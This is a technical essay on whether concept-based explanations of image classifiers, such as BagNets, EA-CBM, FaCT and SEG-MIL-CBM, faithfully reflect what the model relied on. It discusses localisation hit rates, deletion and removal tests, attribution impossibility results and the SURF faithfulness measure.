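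Newer bottleneck designs don't clearly help. One that models the uncertainty of each concept reduced the effect of hiding an unrelated bird part to 0.007, but hiding the relevant part changed the score by only 0.008. If the score depended on the correct image region, hiding the relevant part should have changed it substantially.

### Limiting what each position can see

Brendel and Bethge's solution was to make the receptive field small. Their BagNets replace many of ResNet-50's 3×3 convolutions with 1×1 convolutions, which don't widen the receptive field. Each position then depends on a patch of only 9 × 9, 17 × 17 or 33 × 33 pixels, according to the version. A linear classifier scores every patch, and the logit is the average of these scores. Each term in the average comes from a known patch, although neighbouring patches overlap, so a single pixel usually affects several terms.

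BagNets' accuracy was surprising in 2019. With 17-pixel patches, the correct class was among the top five predictions for 80.5% of ImageNet images, about as good as AlexNet. With 33-pixel patches, the figure was 87.6%, about 5 points below Hesse and colleagues' result for an ordinary ResNet-50. BagNets are also slower because they keep a finer grid. They processed about 155 images per second, compared with 570 for a ResNet-50.

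Each patch contributes to the logits separately, so errors are easy to trace. One BagNet classified a photograph of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple because some patches showed the green edges of a sliced cucumber. BagNets also often recognise the tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the angler holding it.

The price is that a BagNet can't use the arrangement of distant parts. Five loose wheels would give it more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle. In exchange, changes to two areas that are far enough apart never interact:

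effect of hiding both = effect of hiding A + effect of hiding B

Brendel and Bethge tested how closely this holds for ordinary networks by masking scattered squares that covered a quarter of the image, both together and one at a time. In VGG-16, squares more than about 30 pixels apart interacted little. Deeper, more accurate networks showed more interaction, so a list of separate regional effects cannot fully describe their logits.

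Ordinary networks still use much of the same local evidence as BagNets. The researchers hid the 100 squares of 8 × 8 pixels that a BagNet ranked highest, about 13% of the photograph. A ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class fell to between 0.26 and 0.29, depending on the BagNet. Hiding the squares ranked highest by the best of four attribution methods, applied to the ResNet-50 itself, lowered it only to 0.38. This makes it plausible that coarse maps are often roughly right, but the experiment hid image patches and did not test whether positions in the ResNet's own grid align with the image regions beneath them.

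SEG-MIL-CBM also fixes which pixels each term can depend on, by cutting the image into segments before encoding. Its segments follow objects instead of squares, but each prediction requires running the detector and the segmentation network, then encoding every segment separately.

### Training concept maps on annotated regions

Yan and colleagues keep the wide receptive field and train the maps to match regions that people have marked. Their evidence-aligned concept bottleneck model (EA-CBM) applies one filter per concept to a 16 × 16 grid of patch tokens from CLIP's vision transformer and averages each map. They train only the last transformer block, the concept layer and the classifier.

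Three extra training objectives use the marked regions:

1. **Matching.** The model averages the feature vectors inside the marked region. Training makes this average more similar to the filter for the right concept than to the filters for other concepts.
2. **Grounding.** Training raises the concept's map inside the region and lowers it outside. Both areas count equally, however small the region is.
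3. **Matched perturbations.** The model also sees copies of the photograph in which a blurred, noisy fill replaces either the concept's region or a similar-sized area elsewhere on the same object. Training makes the concept's score fall more in the former case and change little in the latter.

The perturbations are there because a map can peak in the right place while the token there carries information from elsewhere. They also separate the effect of losing the part from the general disruption that any patch causes, a problem that Karjauv's garden spider illustrates. The model needs the marked regions only for training.

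#### How accurate are the locations?

The researchers tested the maps on six datasets of objects, buildings, birds and faces. Over three runs, between 83.2% and 99.9% of the maps counted as hits, depending on the dataset. The best of 12 other bottleneck models on each dataset scored between 56.0% and 91.3%. Most of those models were trained without marked regions, and some classify from a single vector for the whole image, so their attribution maps came from the nearest spatial layer. Removing the region objectives from EA-CBM is a fairer comparison. In single runs without them, the hit rate fell to between 17.8% and 64.8%, while classification accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points on five datasets and by 1.6 points on the smallest.

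Both versions average their maps, so their sums over positions are equally exact. Neither this exactness nor the accuracy shows that one version's maps are mostly in the wrong place.

The hit test is lenient. It takes the map's highest point in a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, centres a window of 90 × 90 pixels on it, and counts a hit if the window touches the marked region. The window covers 16% of the photograph, and a peak three tokens away from the region can still count. For a square region of 22 × 22 pixels, about 1% of the image, a randomly placed peak would score a hit

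(90 + 22)² / 224² = 25%

of the time, provided the region isn't close to the border. On the CUB bird photographs the rule is stricter, because the window has to contain a marked point. A random peak would succeed about 16% of the time for a single point, so the 17.8% without region objectives is close to chance.

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is an upper bound on how often the peak itself lies inside the region. But the measure's leniency can't explain the whole improvement. For regions smaller than 1% of the image, EA-CBM averaged 83.8%, while the three models they compared it with scored between 38.8% and 52.1%.

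#### What happens when the region disappears?

A better test of whether a score depends on a region is to remove the region. Yan and colleagues filled it with the average colour of the rest of the photograph, then did the same to one or two areas of about the same size elsewhere on the object. The removal rate in the table is the share of cases where the concept's score fell more after they filled its own region than after they filled another area. If location made no difference, the rate would be about 50%.

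| Dataset | Hits: no region objectives | Hits: matching and grounding | Hits: all three | Removal rate: no region objectives | Removal rate: matching and grounding | Removal rate: all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACO-LVIS (objects) | 39.9% | 82.9% | 83.6% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 78.2% |
| Pascal-Part (objects) | 35.6% | 89.4% | 89.7% | 78.2% | 79.7% | 94.2% |
| MonuMAI (buildings) | 49.2% | 92.4% | 91.3% | 82.3% | 83.6% | 95.5% |
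| FunnyBirds (synthetic birds) | 33.2% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 92.9% | 93.9% | 96.4% |
| CUB (birds) | 17.8% | 98.2% | 98.4% | 66.3% | 66.6% | 96.1% |
| CelebA (faces) | 64.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 76.1% | 90.8% | 100.0% |

In the CUB row, matching and grounding raised the share of hits from 17.8% to 98.2%, but the removal rate hardly changed. Although the maps now peaked near the named part in almost every photograph, the scores depended on that part barely more than before. Adding the perturbations left the share of hits about the same, raised the removal rate to 96.1%, and made the average fall in a concept's score 9.5 times as large.

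A peak in the right place is therefore poor evidence that the concept's score depends on the pixels there. Such a peak is also easy to produce. With the whole encoder frozen, so that the tokens couldn't change, EA-CBM still scored 95.5% on CUB, although its classification accuracy fell from 85.9% to 75.5%.

These results come from single runs, and the removal test resembles the training: both remove the named part and comparable areas, though they fill the gaps differently. The result also depends on the measure. PGCM, a bottleneck model that compares segmented parts with prototypes, had a lower removal rate than EA-CBM on every dataset. But on three of the six datasets, PGCM had a higher ratio of the score change from removing the named part to the change from removing other areas. For the buildings, this ratio was 15.2 for PGCM and 7.7 for EA-CBM.

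#### What does region supervision cost?

Someone has to mark the regions, but only in some of the training images. With regions marked in just 5% of them (200 photographs for CUB), EA-CBM reached 81.7% on CUB and beat the best other model on all six datasets. Training took between 0.3 and 4.6 hours on one graphics card. Prediction still takes a single pass through the encoder.

With an older convolutional version of CLIP, EA-CBM again had the most hits on every dataset, but it classified only 54.3% of the CUB photographs correctly, compared with 67.1% for a plain linear classifier on the same encoder. The region objectives may not be the cause of this lower accuracy, because EA-CBM with this encoder also did worse than the linear classifier on food photographs, where it had no marked regions to train on.

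Region supervision also assumes that people can mark where each concept is. This assumption often fails for concepts discovered from the features. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found one concept for ships' masts, which existing part annotations leave out, and another for the blaze on a dog's face, which is finer than any annotated part.

### Tracing a position back to its pixels

The last option is to leave the positions as they are and calculate which pixels each one draws on. Kim and colleagues do this for networks that already exist. For a given image, they compute a map of how much each pixel supplies to a position's feature vector, which they call its instance-specific effective receptive field. In convolutional networks, the calculation starts at the pixels and works forward. The field of a vector v_j is a weighted sum of the fields of the vectors v_i in the layer before:

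field(v_j) = Σ over i of μ_ij × field(v_i)

μ_ij = (part of v_j that comes from v_i) · v_j / |v_j|²

Suppose v_j is (4, 2), the sum of (3, 1) from one vector and (1, 1) from another. The shares are 14/20 = 0.7 and 6/20 = 0.3. The shares always add up to 1, so multiplying a position's contribution to the logit by its field would spread that contribution over the pixels without changing the total. This gives one possible set of values for m(p, r).

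These shares describe the whole feature vector, but a class may use only part of it. If a class's weights are (0, 1), the local score is 2 and each of the two vectors contributes 1, so shares of 0.7 and 0.3 would be wrong for that class. Kim and colleagues' class maps aren't exact decompositions either, because they subtract the average score over all classes at each position and then discard negative values. For transformers, they use a separate attribution method and reduce each token's result to one number by taking a vector's length, which loses the sign.

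FaCT avoids both problems by tracing one concept at a time. It splits a concept's total activation directly over the pixels, which removes the need to assume that a position matches the region beneath it. If a "beak" activation of 4 includes 1 unit from the water, the pixel map can show that unit on the water. However, the method doesn't work directly on an ordinary network.

Like all B-cos explanations, the pixel map also leaves out how the pixels help determine the weights. Water could raise the beak's activation entirely by changing the weights on the beak's own pixels, and the map would then assign all 4 units to the beak. Removing the water, as in Yan and colleagues' test, would reveal that the activation depends on it.

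## Does a large term mean the model relied on it?

A model relies on a concept if its output would change without that concept. A contribution measures how much the concept added to the logit, given the weights the network used for that image. If the weights are fixed, removing a concept lowers the logit by the concept's contribution. For example, under uniform pooling with a linear head, "beak" contributes 2 to the "waterbird" logit, and setting "beak" to zero throughout the feature grid lowers that logit by 2. If the weights depend on the activations, removing one concept also changes the weights on the others, so the drop in the logit can differ from the contribution in size and even in sign.

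Take the B-cos unit with B = 2 and weights (1, 0) again. For the inputs x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 4, the output is 1.8. Setting one input at a time to zero gives these results:

| Input | Term in the sum | Output without this input | Effect of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 3 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| x₂ = 4 | 0 | 3 | −1.2 |

The term for x₂ is zero, yet removing x₂ raises the output by two thirds. The terms add up to the output, but the effects of removal add up to only 0.6.

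Attention behaves similarly. In the running example, the empty top right position has an attention weight of 0.1 and contributes nothing to "waterbird". If we drop that position, the softmax divides its weight among the other three in proportion to their existing weights. The beak's weight rises from 0.7 to 0.78, and the logit rises from 6.5 to 7.17.

A position can also have a large term even though removing it would not change the logit. With max pooling per concept, "water" adds 2 points, all assigned to one of the two positions at the bottom that tie for the highest "water" value. Removing that position leaves the logit unchanged, because the other one has the same value.

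### A general limit on exact sums

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem extends to all attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

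For model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, such attributions can be no better than random guessing for predicting what happens when a feature changes. Raising a feature with a positive attribution may not raise the output, and a feature with zero attribution may still affect it.

Suppose a model has one feature, and its output is 0 at the baseline and 3 at the actual input. Completeness requires the feature's attribution to be 3. But the output may have risen to 5 between the two and be falling again at the actual input, so that slightly increasing the feature would lower the output.

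The theorem concerns the worst case over all models in the class, so attributions may still be informative for a particular network. It exempts linear models, so fixed coefficients are safe to use for questions about the final feature grid. It doesn't directly cover FaCT, whose terms depend on the network's layers and not only on the function they compute, but the same failure occurs in the B-cos unit. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times on changed inputs.

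### Only differences between logits decide the class

Adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the ranking of the classes nor their softmax probabilities. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, apply this to maps of contributions: adding the same map to every class's map leaves the prediction unchanged. They therefore subtract one class's map from another's, which removes whatever the two classes share.

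With average pooling, the running example gives:

| Part | "waterbird" | "landbird" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "beak" | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| "water" | 1 | −1 | +2 |
| bias | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| logit | 3.5 | 1.5 | +2 |

"Beak" is the largest term in both logits, but it counts slightly against the prediction.

The sign of a single term is no more reliable. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) notes that adding a constant to one channel's weights for every class changes the heatmap but not the probabilities. If we subtract 3 from the "beak" weight of both classes, "beak" contributes −1 to "waterbird" and −0.5 to "landbird". Both signs have flipped, but the difference is still −0.5.

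*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a network deliberately altered to sum the activations in one corner of its last pooling layer, multiply the total by 10, and add the result to every logit. The change leaves the network's probabilities the same for every image. But Grad-CAM heatmaps that should locate a soccer ball become badly distorted when computed from the logit, while those computed from the probability stay the same. An exact decomposition of the altered logit would correctly give that corner a large term, even though the amount added from it has no influence on the prediction.

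A term's relevance also depends on which classes are compared. In the basketball photograph that FaCT misclassified, a jersey concept that added equally to both sports couldn't explain why one beat the other, but it might well explain why both beat "garden spider". Setpal and Liu also define a version that subtracts the average map over all classes. With 1,000 classes, a concept shared by only two of them would still stand out on such a map, so explaining why one sport beat the other requires subtracting one sport's map from the other's.

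They point out that if a position's difference is zero against every other class, the position doesn't influence the prediction. This is true of the feature vector at that position when the head is linear. The corresponding image region may still affect the prediction, because earlier layers can carry information from that region to other positions.

Differences between classes are also useful in training. Setpal and Liu penalise the background's contributions to these differences so that a network learns to rely on the object. If they penalised the ordinary maps, the network could reduce the penalty by shifting every class's map equally, without changing any prediction.

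### Other terms with the same total

Even after we fix which classes to compare, we can divide the total in many ways. For example, three methods each split the B-cos unit's output of 1.8 exactly between its two inputs. Using the weights the unit applied gives 1.8 and 0, while using its gradient gives 2.95 and −1.15. Starting from zero, adding the inputs one at a time and averaging each input's effect over both orders gives 2.4 and −0.6.

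A different dictionary of concepts can change the terms just as much. In the running example, replace "water" with a concept called "wading bird", whose direction is (1, 1), equal parts beak and water. The class weights (2, 1) give it a coefficient of 3. A water position with the vector (0, 2) now consists of 2 units of "wading bird" minus 2 units of "beak", so it still contributes (6 − 4)/4 = 0.5. Over the whole image the contributions become:

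| Dictionary | "beak" | The other concept | Total without bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| "beak" and "water" | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| "beak" and "wading bird" | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The contribution of "beak" has fallen from 2 to 0, although the network, the photograph and the logit are the same. Requiring activations to be non-negative would rule out this dictionary for this image, but not every alternative dictionary.

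In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) compared two dictionaries for the same frozen ImageNet classifier, each with 25 concepts per class. For the named dictionary, they fixed the activations to CLIP's red-circle scores for the concepts and learned only the directions. For the unnamed one, they learned both. Features rebuilt from either dictionary gave the same predicted class as the original features (agreement of 1.000 over 500 classes). But removing the top concepts did far more damage with the named dictionary, which scored 0.902 on their deletion test, against 0.507 for the unnamed one. Agreement on the predicted class is therefore weak evidence of which concepts matter.

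The percentages that Akash and colleagues print beside each concept measure its share in rebuilding the features, not its contribution to the logit. The formula contains no class weights, so a concept could have the largest share and still add nothing to the class's logit.

Retraining with the same method produces different dictionaries. FaCT's autoencoders had stability scores of 0.76 and 0.70 when compared across limits of 8, 16 and 32 active concepts per position at the same dictionary size. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues note that other researchers reported about 0.5 for autoencoders of this type trained from different random starting points, but that work used different models, layers and data. These scores don't measure how much the contributions to a given logit change between dictionaries.

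**The baseline** affects the result whenever a method measures contributions relative to a reference image. In the running example, "water" has an average activation of 1 and contributes 1 point if the reference average is zero. If the reference average is 1.5, "water" contributes −0.5. The contribution is then negative even though the photograph contains water, because the reference contains more.

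**The layer** also affects the terms. FaCT can split the "school bus" logit into concepts from a late layer or an early one, so a small term for yellow in one list doesn't contradict a large term for wheels in the other.

### What a list of large terms can hide

People usually see only the largest terms, and often only the positive ones. Eisenberg and colleagues set negative segment contributions to zero in their heatmaps, which hides evidence against the class, as Grad-CAM's clipping does. In their example figures, the displayed contributions add up to one. A logit of 1 made up of 30 points for the class and 29 against it would look as secure as a logit of 1 made up of a single positive point.

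A short list of concepts can also leave out a lot. When Eisenberg and colleagues restricted their classifier for 200 bird species to about five concepts in total, its accuracy fell almost to chance. With weaker restrictions, it used most of the concepts in its vocabulary. This result is about the whole classifier, not a single photograph, but it suggests that a handful of concepts can't replace the full model.

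A residual, such as the unnamed complement in multi-dimensional concept discovery, can be larger than any named term. The sum is still exact, but "livery was the main reason" then means only that livery was the largest named term.

A concept's name may also misdescribe what it measures. If a network computes the "tail colour" score from a bird's head, the term for tail colour can be large and numerically correct even when the tail is hidden.

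When Eisenberg and colleagues compared their model's concepts with human labels of bird attributes, the results gave only modest support for the concepts' names. Over the full ranking, contributions did slightly better than a control that attached names to segments through attention, with a mean average precision of 18.4% against 17.1%. But among the top five attributes, the ones a reader would look at, the control was right more often, at 29.9% against 26.3%.

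### What happens when researchers delete the concepts?

A deletion test removes concepts in order of claimed importance and measures how fast the logit or accuracy falls. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues ran one on eight images from each of 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. They ranked the same FaCT concepts by contribution, by saliency (the gradient of the logit with respect to each activation) and by Sobol indices, so only the measure of importance differed.

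In both DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50, removing concepts in order of contribution gave the steepest falls in the top logit and overall accuracy, and the advantage was larger at earlier layers. With fixed weights, removing the largest contributions first must lower the logit fastest. Concepts in the last block come close to that case, so earlier layers are a more demanding test.

The competing rankings were fairly weak. Saliency doesn't account for how active a concept is, so it can rank an absent concept highly, even though deleting that concept has no effect. Sobol indices require many forward passes. *CRAFT* uses a sampling setting of 32 for its small sets of concepts, but FaCT's dictionaries were so large that the researchers had to lower it to 4. Even then, each image required more than 32,000 forward passes. With so few samples, the estimated indices may have been too noisy to rank the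 concepts well.

#### The always-on concepts

At the second block, removing only a few concepts made accuracy collapse. These concepts were active in every image, and the researchers suspect that the concepts store an average feature vector that the autoencoder needs for every reconstruction. This is plausible because the autoencoder has no biases, so it needs some other way to add a constant.

The researchers then repeated the test at the early layers without removing these concepts. The sudden collapse disappeared, but ranking by contribution still gave steeper falls than the alternatives. The rerun is better evidence for the contributions than the original result, because a concept present in every photograph may be essential to the network but does little to explain why the network classified this one as a school bus.

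#### Deleting segments of bird photographs

Eisenberg and colleagues tested SEG-MIL-CBM, their model that combines separate image segments, on 3,000 photographs from the CUB bird dataset. For deletion, they replaced the feature vectors of the top-ranked segments with zeros. For insertion, they started with zeros everywhere and restored the top-ranked segments. They reran the model each time, so it computed new attention weights. The deletion and insertion scores are areas under the resulting curves:

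| Ranking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Prediction kept with only the top segment | Prediction changed without the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contribution | 0.444 | 0.670 | 90.5% | 22.2% |
| attention weight alone | 0.445 | 0.670 | 90.5% | 22.2% |
| segment area | 0.475 | 0.657 | 84.8% | 18.3% |
| CLIP score | 0.486 | 0.656 | 84.9% | 17.6% |
| classifier score alone | 0.474 | 0.650 | 83.5% | 19.8% |
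| random, matched for area | 0.497 | 0.647 | 83.3% | 15.7% |
| random | 0.555 | 0.620 | 68.2% | 6.9% |

Ranking segments by contribution clearly beats a random order, but about half of the improvement in the deletion score comes from segment size. Random segments matched for area lower the score from 0.555 to 0.497. Ranking by attention alone works almost as well as ranking by the full contribution, so the test supports the model's choice of segments but gives almost no evidence about the concept terms. Eisenberg and colleagues draw the same distinction.

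Removing the five highest-ranked segments left the prediction unchanged in 78% of the photographs. The remaining segments may have contained enough evidence by themselves, in which case the top five were sufficient for the prediction but not necessary.

Setting a segment's feature vector to zero also doesn't fully remove the segment, because the attention network still gives it a weight and the biases in the concept head and the classifier still give it a score. Dropping the segment from the list would be a different test and could give different results.

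### Can a test avoid deletion?

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reject deletion tests for two reasons. First, it's unclear how to delete a concept, since setting it to zero may leave traces of it or disturb other concepts. Second, the altered features may be unlike any that the network normally receives, so its response may be poor evidence of how it handles real images. The always-on concepts are an example of the second problem. The later layers normally never receive features without them, so accuracy may collapse after deletion partly because the features are unfamiliar.

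Their alternative, called SURF, leaves the image and its features alone. It multiplies each concept's activation by the importance that the explanation gives it, adds the products for each class, and compares the results with the network's actual outputs. One of its two error measures is the average absolute error over all logits. The other compares probabilities:

error = ½ × Σ over classes of |p_c − p̂_c|

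Here p_c is the network's probability for class c and p̂_c is the probability computed from the explanation. An error of 0 means the probabilities match, and an error of 1 means they don't overlap.

Kumar and Ahuja checked the measure with explanations whose quality they knew in advance. A perfect explanation used the classifier's own weights. They then randomised the importances, and finally the concept directions too. They compared SURF with the measures from two earlier methods. ICE rebuilds the features from the concepts, and ConceptSHAP trains a small network to do so. The table gives the error in the probabilities:

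| Explanation | SURF | ICE's measure | ConceptSHAP's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| the classifier's own weights | 0 | 0 | 0.865 |
| random importances | 0.862 | 0 | 0.865 |
| random importances and directions | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 |

ICE's measure doesn't use the importances, so its result is the same when they are random. The completely random explanation scores best on ConceptSHAP's measure, at least in the version trained to match the classifier's probabilities. Keeping the predicted class is a poor test of an explanation, because with random importances the explanation's top class still matched the network's for 97.5% of images, although its probabilities were almost entirely wrong.

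#### How seven methods scored

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods that discover concepts without labels, with five concepts per class, on a ResNet-50 that recognises 101 kinds of object. The sparse autoencoder had the lowest error in the probabilities, at 0.195. The error was 0.426 for multi-dimensional concept discovery, 0.628 for ICE and 0.878 for CRAFT. On another network, VGG11, the autoencoder's error was higher, at 0.567. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful to the original model.

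These errors measure how well a reader could calculate the network's output from what the explanation shows. For multi-dimensional concept discovery, the researchers left out the complement because a reader can't interpret it, so the remaining terms no longer added up exactly to the output. For *CRAFT*, they used its Sobol indices as weights. Sobol indices have no sign and aren't designed to multiply activations, which probably accounts for some of the error. At the last layer, the same concepts might give much smaller errors with coefficients taken from the class weights.

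Most of the methods also find a separate set of concepts for each class, using only images of that class. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that these concepts badly describe images of other classes, which matters because their measures count errors on every class.

SURF and deletion tests can rank methods differently. HU-MCD, a successor to multi-dimensional concept discovery, looked more faithful than the original in its own deletion test. Under SURF, it looked more faithful only when both methods used few concepts, and the original did better when they used more. Akash and colleagues found that even insertion and deletion tests give different rankings. Their named concepts scored highest for insertion on ImageNet, while FACE, a method that fits its concepts to the classifier's outputs, scored highest for deletion.

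SURF avoids the problems of deletion by checking whether the terms add up, rather than whether the model relied on them. The B-cos unit's terms of 1.8 and 0 add up exactly. SURF also currently applies only to a network's final layer, where the remaining computation is linear, so a correct coefficient gives the effect of changing an activation. For earlier layers, researchers still have to change something and observe the result.

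### Can people read the concepts?

A correct term is useful only if people understand the concept it belongs to. For the study in which volunteers rated FaCT's concepts above ordinary B-cos channels, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues sampled 100 early and 100 late concepts from a DenseNet-121, along with 60 channels. Each question showed the ten images that most activated a concept or channel. Every FaCT concept appeared in two questions, one with pixel maps and one without, for a total of 460 questions divided among ten groups.

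With 38 people in ten groups, only about four people rated each question. That is too few to make the results for single concepts reliable, though the average over 100 concepts is fairly reliable. For example, one early background concept gained 3 points out of 5 when volunteers could see the maps, but that figure compares two groups of about four people.

The ratings correlated with the researchers' automatic measure of consistency, which compares the highlighted parts of different images. For the late concepts, the correlation was positive for all 38 volunteers and above 0.7 for 20 of them. This suggests that people gave high ratings to concepts that pick out similar things.

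The volunteers rated how interpretable each concept seemed but didn't have to name it, so two people could both give a concept five points and disagree about what it was. The volunteers also never saw a contribution or a prediction, so the study doesn't show whether people can use the terms to understand a decision. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful explanation may still be uninterpretable, and some of their concepts got low ratings. Nobody knows whether a model without such concepts could be as accurate.

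### The case for reading terms from the forward pass

Defenders of these methods can accept most of this. Eisenberg and colleagues call their explanation an "accountable trace of model evidence" and say that their tests don't show a complete causal picture of the scene. The trace records which segments the model weighted heavily, which concepts supported the class, and how much each one added to the logit. These are facts about the model's computation, whereas a heatmap from a separate explanation method might not correspond to any step in it.

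A large term isn't necessarily a large cause, even when the explanation is faithful to the model. Kumar and Ahuja, who criticize most concept explanations, accept that a model with a built-in explanation needs no separate check of faithfulness. In their sense of the word, this is right, because the explanation and the model are the same calculation. But a company's accounts can correctly show that one product brought in half of the revenue, and if the company dropped that product, revenue could still fall by less than half because some customers would buy another of its products instead.

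The terms can still narrow down what to test. When FaCT's autoencoder sits at the last block, each class has at most 784 non-zero terms per image. A researcher could set these activations to zero one at a time and rerun the remaining layers, which takes at most 784 short passes. This would directly measure each concept's effect at each position. However, it would miss activations that matter only in combination, and it would still produce some features that the network never normally receives.
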